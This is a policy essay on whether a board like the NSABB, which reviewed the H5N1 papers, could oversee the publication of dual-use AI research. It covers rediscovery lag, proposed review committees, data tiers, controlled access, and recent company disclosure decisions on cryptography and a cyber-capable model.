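
| Company withholds for | Rediscovery and release after | Delay to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 30 days |
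| 90 days | 180 days | 90 days |
| 365 days | 90 days | 90 days |

The delay is most useful if defenders can finish their work before it ends. A 90-day delay is enough if hospitals need 60 days to repair the weakness, but it helps much less if they need two years.

The lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is one rough indication of how quickly others catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, measured from when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a set of benchmarks. A 90-day review, the target for the new federal body in biology, would take up almost the whole lag. If reviewers then decided to withhold the result, others would catch up just three days later.

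Several things make this lag only a rough guide to how fast rivals would rediscover a withheld method:

- It depends on the date and the model. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the best American open-weight model 177 days behind in December.
- It depends on the measure. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.
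- It starts when a closed model becomes publicly available. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the full time from discovery to an open equivalent may be longer.
- It measures overall performance. A rival might reach the same score by another route without finding the withheld method, or find the method long before its own model catches up.

The lag may also partly reflect copying. Critics say Chinese developers catch up through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot has denied this and attributed the progress of its earlier Kimi K3 to original design work. If the critics are right, a method that a company kept entirely private might stay secret longer than the lag suggests.

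Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this calculation. They think researchers should ignore the chance that another group will soon publish the same result and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every laboratory published because another might, none would hold back. Their rule makes sense if most capable laboratories would follow it, because rivals would then withhold the result too. But a company acting alone still needs to know how much time it will gain, because a single rival can end the delay for everyone by publishing.

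### Where the analogy is weak

In 2011 the government could address its request to two journals. AI researchers can bypass journals by posting a preprint, a paper that has not gone through journal review, or by publishing on their company's website. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* warns that in biology, too, preprints may remove any gatekeeping role journals play.

Private funding also reduces governments' influence over AI research. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC) rely largely on government grants, while companies pay for most leading language models. Development is also spread across many countries, so rules in one may not prevent misuse in another. Biology has the same international problem, as the Dutch export licence showed, but the US government had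 some influence over the Rotterdam experiments because it had funded them.

AI researchers also lack an agreed list of dangerous experiments, whereas the NSABB had seven categories of them before it saw the H5N1 papers. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* reports that the AI industry has no common approach to evaluating even biological models for risk. Two companies could therefore assess the same method and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

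Grinbaum and Adomaitis try to fill this gap by adapting the board's work. They argue that nothing in the definition of DURC limits it to biology, and they rewrite its seven categories for language models. The category for research that makes a vaccine less effective, for example, becomes one for models that outpace fact-checking tools and watermarks, the hidden marks that identify machine-written text.

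They are right that the definition can cover AI, and the invented hospital paper would probably meet it. But they also say that powerful generative AI research in general should count as DURC. Much research on language models, such as work on translation, poses no direct threat of the kind the definition requires. Some of their categories also don't correspond closely to the original ones. For example, they match changing the species a microbe can infect with the falling cost of using language models, which applies to almost every model.

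Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want to ban this research, and they think the label's value is partly symbolic. They also warn that the board's later recommendations had little lasting effect on science, partly because biologists found terms such as "highly unlikely but still credible" hard to apply. An AI list would need more concrete terms.

### Where the analogy holds

AI may be easier to oversee than biology in one respect. Many universities and institutes can do dangerous biology, whereas the leading closed AI models in autumn 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agreement among a few such companies could cover much of the most advanced AI work, at least until others caught up. The companies also control their own weights and code, so they can withhold them without a journal's cooperation.

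AI research also has the problem Osterholm identified in 2012, when the experts advising the board did the same kind of research as the H5N1 authors. The people best able to judge a new training method often work for the company that developed it or for a competitor. These companies may want to release a model to attract customers, or they may cite danger to keep a valuable method from rivals. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy, and that restrictions could concentrate power in a few wealthy groups and countries. The H5N1 authors, by contrast, wanted to publish, so the board had little reason to suspect them of exaggerating the danger.

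### The National Academies workshop

In April 2025 the National Academies held a workshop on publishing biology done with AI and other computational methods. Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the NSABB who took part in the H5N1 review, argued that review should start much earlier because "the publication stage is way too late" (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). He also said that most people who review papers for dual-use risks do not know what the concerns are, and that authors can try one journal after another until one accepts their work.

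Imperiale also described a committee that the American Society for Microbiology created after the H5N1 dispute to examine worrying papers submitted to its journals. The committee had asked authors for changes but never rejected a paper on safety or security grounds. The board's reviews, similarly, mostly changed how authors presented their work.

Other speakers agreed about timing. Valda Vinson of *Science* called journals the last step and wanted risks assessed before submission. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said that the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for dangerous material but need more resources to do so. He favoured releasing information in stages, since nobody can take it back once it is public.

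Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that this would work for every product. A scientist can publish part of a dataset, but a developer either gives someone a biological design system or does not. "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control," he said. His point applies most strongly to downloadable models, since a developer that hosts a model can still limit what each user does with it.

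Speakers disagreed about who should assess the risks. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, thought researchers understood their own systems better than funders did. Imperiale replied that researchers are often too optimistic, and admitted that he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention before he joined the NSABB. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad did not want researchers to be responsible for setting up and running restricted access. Several participants added that researchers in industry have little incentive to publish in journals and more freedom over how they release their work, so journal rules would not cover many of them.

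Imperiale's case for upstream review is strong when the danger is foreseeable, as it was for H5N1. It is harder to apply to AI because, as Whittlestone and Ovadya note, much AI research develops general capabilities with many uses. A reviewer could spot the danger in a proposal to build a cheap model for attacking hospitals, but might approve one to make training cheaper in general. The hazard in the second project would appear only when someone tested the result. AI developers would therefore need a second check before release, even with good review at the start.

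Workshop participants suggested a "Capability of Concern" list, modelled on the DURC categories, to help researchers recognise results that could be dangerous. It would begin with the most dangerous capabilities and require the strongest precautions for them. A few participants worried that fixed measures of risk could also deter useful work, including research on countermeasures.

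## What AI counterparts have been proposed or tried?

Since 2018, researchers have proposed several AI counterparts to the NSABB, and AI companies have tried arrangements that resemble parts of it. Most proposals place the reviewers inside a university, conference or company. In practice, developers have usually kept the final decision on what to publish.

### Early proposals

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested "pre-publication risk assessment in technical areas of special concern". The 26 authors came from universities, campaign groups and companies, including OpenAI. They proposed the idea as a topic for further research and did not settle who would assess the work or what power the assessors would have.

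The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) made a fuller case in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2. She listed ten factors to weigh before publication. Several match the NSABB's four attributes, but she added others, including whether victims would find out that someone had harmed them and could trace the source.

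Crootof did not settle who should weigh these factors. She mentioned the researchers, their institution, an independent board, a government and an international body as possibilities, and thought different harms might need different reviewers. Compliance could be voluntary, or governments could encourage it through grant conditions, tax incentives and liability for harm.

She also described early signs that voluntary restraint was spreading. The researchers who built Grover decided against releasing a large version, partly because of OpenAI's argument. AI21 Labs released a text generator of limited size, reasoning that others had already published models as large. That reasoning shows that such restraint is fragile, since one developer's release gives every other developer a reason to match it.

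### Three designs for a review committee

Later proposals specified who would do the reviewing. Jordan's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) proposed a committee at each research institution, modelled on the biosafety committees that oversee genetic engineering. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, asked conferences and journals to set up their own panels. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposed boards inside AI companies.

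| Design | Who reviews | When | Power | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional committee (Jordan) | At least seven members, one of them from outside the institution, with a federal committee for the riskiest projects | Before the project starts | Most projects that carry some risk need its approval | Jordan warns that a lack of appeals causes trouble but does not design an appeal process |
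| Conference or journal panel (Partnership on AI) | Experts from several disciplines | After submission | It can suggest redaction, staged release or access for vetted people, and the venue can refuse the paper | Each venue decides |
| Company board (Wasil and colleagues) | At least one member each from the safety, governance and security teams | Before publication or release, and preferably earlier too | It makes recommendations, unless the company chooses to make them binding | The company's leaders |

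Jordan's design is the closest to upstream review. Researchers would declare any dual-use concerns at the start and explain how they planned to share their results. She sorted AI systems into four risk groups, mostly by how far a system might weaken human abilities or judgement. Autocorrect software falls into the second group because it might make people worse at writing, and research in that group would need approval before it began. A committee using these groups would spend much of its time reviewing projects that would be of no use to an attacker.

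She modelled her federal committee on an NIH committee that had held public hearings on risky genetic research. That precedent was weak because NIH had changed the committee's role in April 2019, six months before her paper appeared, and given it a broader remit to discuss new technologies.

The Partnership on AI made six recommendations, and the conference panel was the last. The others were:

- Researchers should report what their work contributes, what its consequences might be and how much computing power it used. The last figure helps others judge what an imitator would need.
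- They should discuss possible consequences openly with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review those consequences early in a project.
- Leaders should also praise people who point out risks.
- Ordinary peer reviewers should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences.

The separate panel, not the peer reviewers, would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish, and it would not rely only on the risks the authors had listed. The Partnership feared that authors would otherwise hide the worst risks to avoid rejection. This division of labour is sensible, and the NSABB had no equivalent because it judged both the danger and the authors' explanation of it.

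The Partnership on AI also encouraged AI researchers to consider a body like the NSABB, preferably before an event like the 2001 anthrax attacks forced them to. It saw two weaknesses in the NSABB. The board covered only one country, and it reversed its first recommendation, so it was unclear whether the authors and journals would have followed it. On its project page, the Partnership suggested a pool of outside experts who would sign confidentiality agreements and advise on difficult cases. Small organisations could use the pool without setting up their own committees.

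Wasil and colleagues named the NSABB as an inspiration for the review boards they proposed. Board members would read each abstract, exempt harmless papers and write a recommendation on the rest. Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten full reviews a year at a typical company. They acknowledged that employees who advised against a release might fear retaliation from managers who wanted it.

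Their most original idea is a way to protect credit for discoveries. A team would write up a sensitive result, add a secure timestamp and store it in an encrypted private archive. It would publish the paper when another team published something similar, or could do so after a set time. Scientists could then prove they had been first without helping rivals in the meantime. But a rival who made the same discovery and kept it secret would not trigger publication, so the first team might go on withholding a method that attackers already had.

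### Which ideas were taken up

Conferences adopted the mildest ideas. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, and in 2021 it introduced a checklist. It also set up an ethics review board for submissions. The Partnership on AI deserves little credit for the statement or the checklist, since NeurIPS announced both before the Partnership published its recommendations.

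Some institutions adopted internal review. Wasil and colleagues reported that in 2021 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI began requiring ethics approval before it funded a project, and that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. The group's role is much like that of the proposed company boards, though it covers models rather than papers. Congress has not created the federal committee that Jordan proposed.

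### Tiers for biological data

A newer proposal would control the data used to train biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4. Most data would stay at BDL-0, with no restrictions. The top level would cover data that could teach a model how to make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous.

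Some early evidence suggests this could work. When developers left certain viruses out of their training data, their models performed worse on tasks involving those viruses. But some models predict how viruses will behave from genetic sequences alone, and according to the proposal, the levels would need revision if that approach proved powerful enough.

The controls become stricter at each level. At BDL-3, researchers would need approval for each use and would work inside a secure computing system instead of downloading the data. For BDL-4, the proposal lists "pre-screening", which it does not define, and further technical safeguards. It does not call for a government body to review manuscripts before publication.

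The proposed review would start earlier, with the lead researcher classifying the data before collecting any. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new independent federal agency, the Pathogen Data Board, would write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Researchers could appeal to a separate independent body. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists, which would require an act of Congress.

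### Controlled access through IBBIS

An October 2025 paper in *Science* used the kind of controlled access that was unavailable in 2012. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues studied AI protein design and the screening of DNA orders. They published their main findings but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

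The authors and the journal decided what to withhold, and IBBIS controls who may see it. Applicants must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. More hazardous material carries stricter conditions.

IBBIS was ready to handle requests when the paper appeared. But it has not faced the pressure that a channel for the H5N1 details would have, because far fewer people need this dataset urgently.

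### The cryptography papers

Anthropic has taken a different approach to discoveries about encryption. In July 2026, its researchers used an AI model to find weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and in a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither finding affected systems in use. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that the company consulted outside academics, gave advance copies to government and industry, and coordinated the announcement with HAWK's developers.

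This follows a custom in computer security, where people who find a flaw tell whoever can fix it before telling the public. The Partnership on AI had pointed out that the custom is hard to apply to much AI research, because often no single organisation can fix the problem. Cryptography is easier because encryption systems have known designers and users can switch to alternatives.

On 30 November Anthropic published a larger set of results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), made up of 21 cryptographers serving in a personal capacity, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers had formed the group as speculation spread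 online about AI breaking encryption. The group's website does not name a convener.

Anthropic had shared the results with several CIRG members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. CIRG describes its role as advising on how to disclose a break, inform the people affected and plan for stronger systems. It had no authority to stop the papers, and its assessment does not mention asking for changes.

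The group concluded that the new attack was far from practical. The attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> steps on a quantum computer to break even the smallest versions of two US encryption standards. That is vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks need, and those are already out of reach. The members advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards and to choose the highest security level they could.

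Some members had a stake in the subject, as the flu experts did in 2012. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, for example, helped design both standards. The members' stake matters less here because Anthropic published the mathematics, and anyone with the training can check it.

### The unpublished findings

A harder case became public in the same week. The Record reported in December that AI had also led to unpublished discoveries about encryption already in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They announced that the weaknesses existed but withheld the methods and exact dates of discovery.

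This is close to the redaction the NSABB recommended in 2011, but it suits cryptography better because people can act on the warning by adopting existing replacement standards, without knowing how the attack works. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

The secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that others could too, and both acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. They do not say who would have decided if they and the government had disagreed. Outsiders also cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. CIRG had just urged AI laboratories to share what they tried and which systems resisted attack, but the two companies can share less of this because they are withholding their methods.

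### When the developer restricts the reviewer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its assessment in November 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

Unlike in the H5N1 case, the company under review here restricted its reviewer. METR kept some independence, since the terms announced in October let Anthropic require narrow redactions but not veto METR's reports, and METR publicly criticised an earlier Anthropic report for understating the acceleration. Anthropic may well have a sound reason for the redactions, because the evidence might help less careful developers. But the evidence would also help competitors, and readers cannot tell which concern mattered more.

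### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided by itself how to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* lists Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the partners and says that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Working with Mozilla, Anthropic found several serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed.

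In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so the selected organisations had about two months' head start. No outside reviewer had to approve the list of partners or the length of the delay, so Anthropic could act quickly. It also had a strong reason to help defenders. But a company that chooses alone can also favour its customers, and another developer with a similar model could have released it at once.

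### Objections and replies

Critics of an AI review board worry that large companies would control it. Crootof also saw a risk that companies would use safety as a pretext for secrecy. She answered that they can describe what a system does and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise weak excuses. This works when outsiders can test the claims. They could do so with the lattice papers, but not with the evidence removed from METR's report. Wasil and colleagues suggested that an outside organisation might eventually run their boards. Bloomfield and colleagues go further, wanting a neutral authority that does not fund the research it oversees.

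Delay is easier to manage. The Partnership on AI warned that researchers would resent or avoid a slow process, and proposed a quick way to clear low-risk work. Wasil and colleagues suggested a limit of about two weeks, the same time CIRG's members had with the lattice results. That is short compared with the recent lag of open-weight models. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines because NIH committees can take months to decide who may use genetic data.

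Restrictions may also harm open science by making results harder to check and shutting out small laboratories. The proposed designs therefore keep restrictions narrow. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave most biological data open and lift the controls on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak. They also want Congress to pay for a shared secure computing system, because small laboratories could not afford their own. Without that money, their plan would favour rich institutions.

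The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers lack authority. Authors can bypass a conference panel by posting their paper online, and company leaders can ignore their boards. Jordan warned that a review system needs the backing of a powerful agency. Crootof suggested that funders could make risk assessment a condition of their grants, though this would not reach companies that pay for their own research. Only Bloomfield and colleagues propose rules that would bind everyone, and they concede that the rules will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar ones. The US policy of July 2026, which largely exempts computational research, did not adopt their approach.
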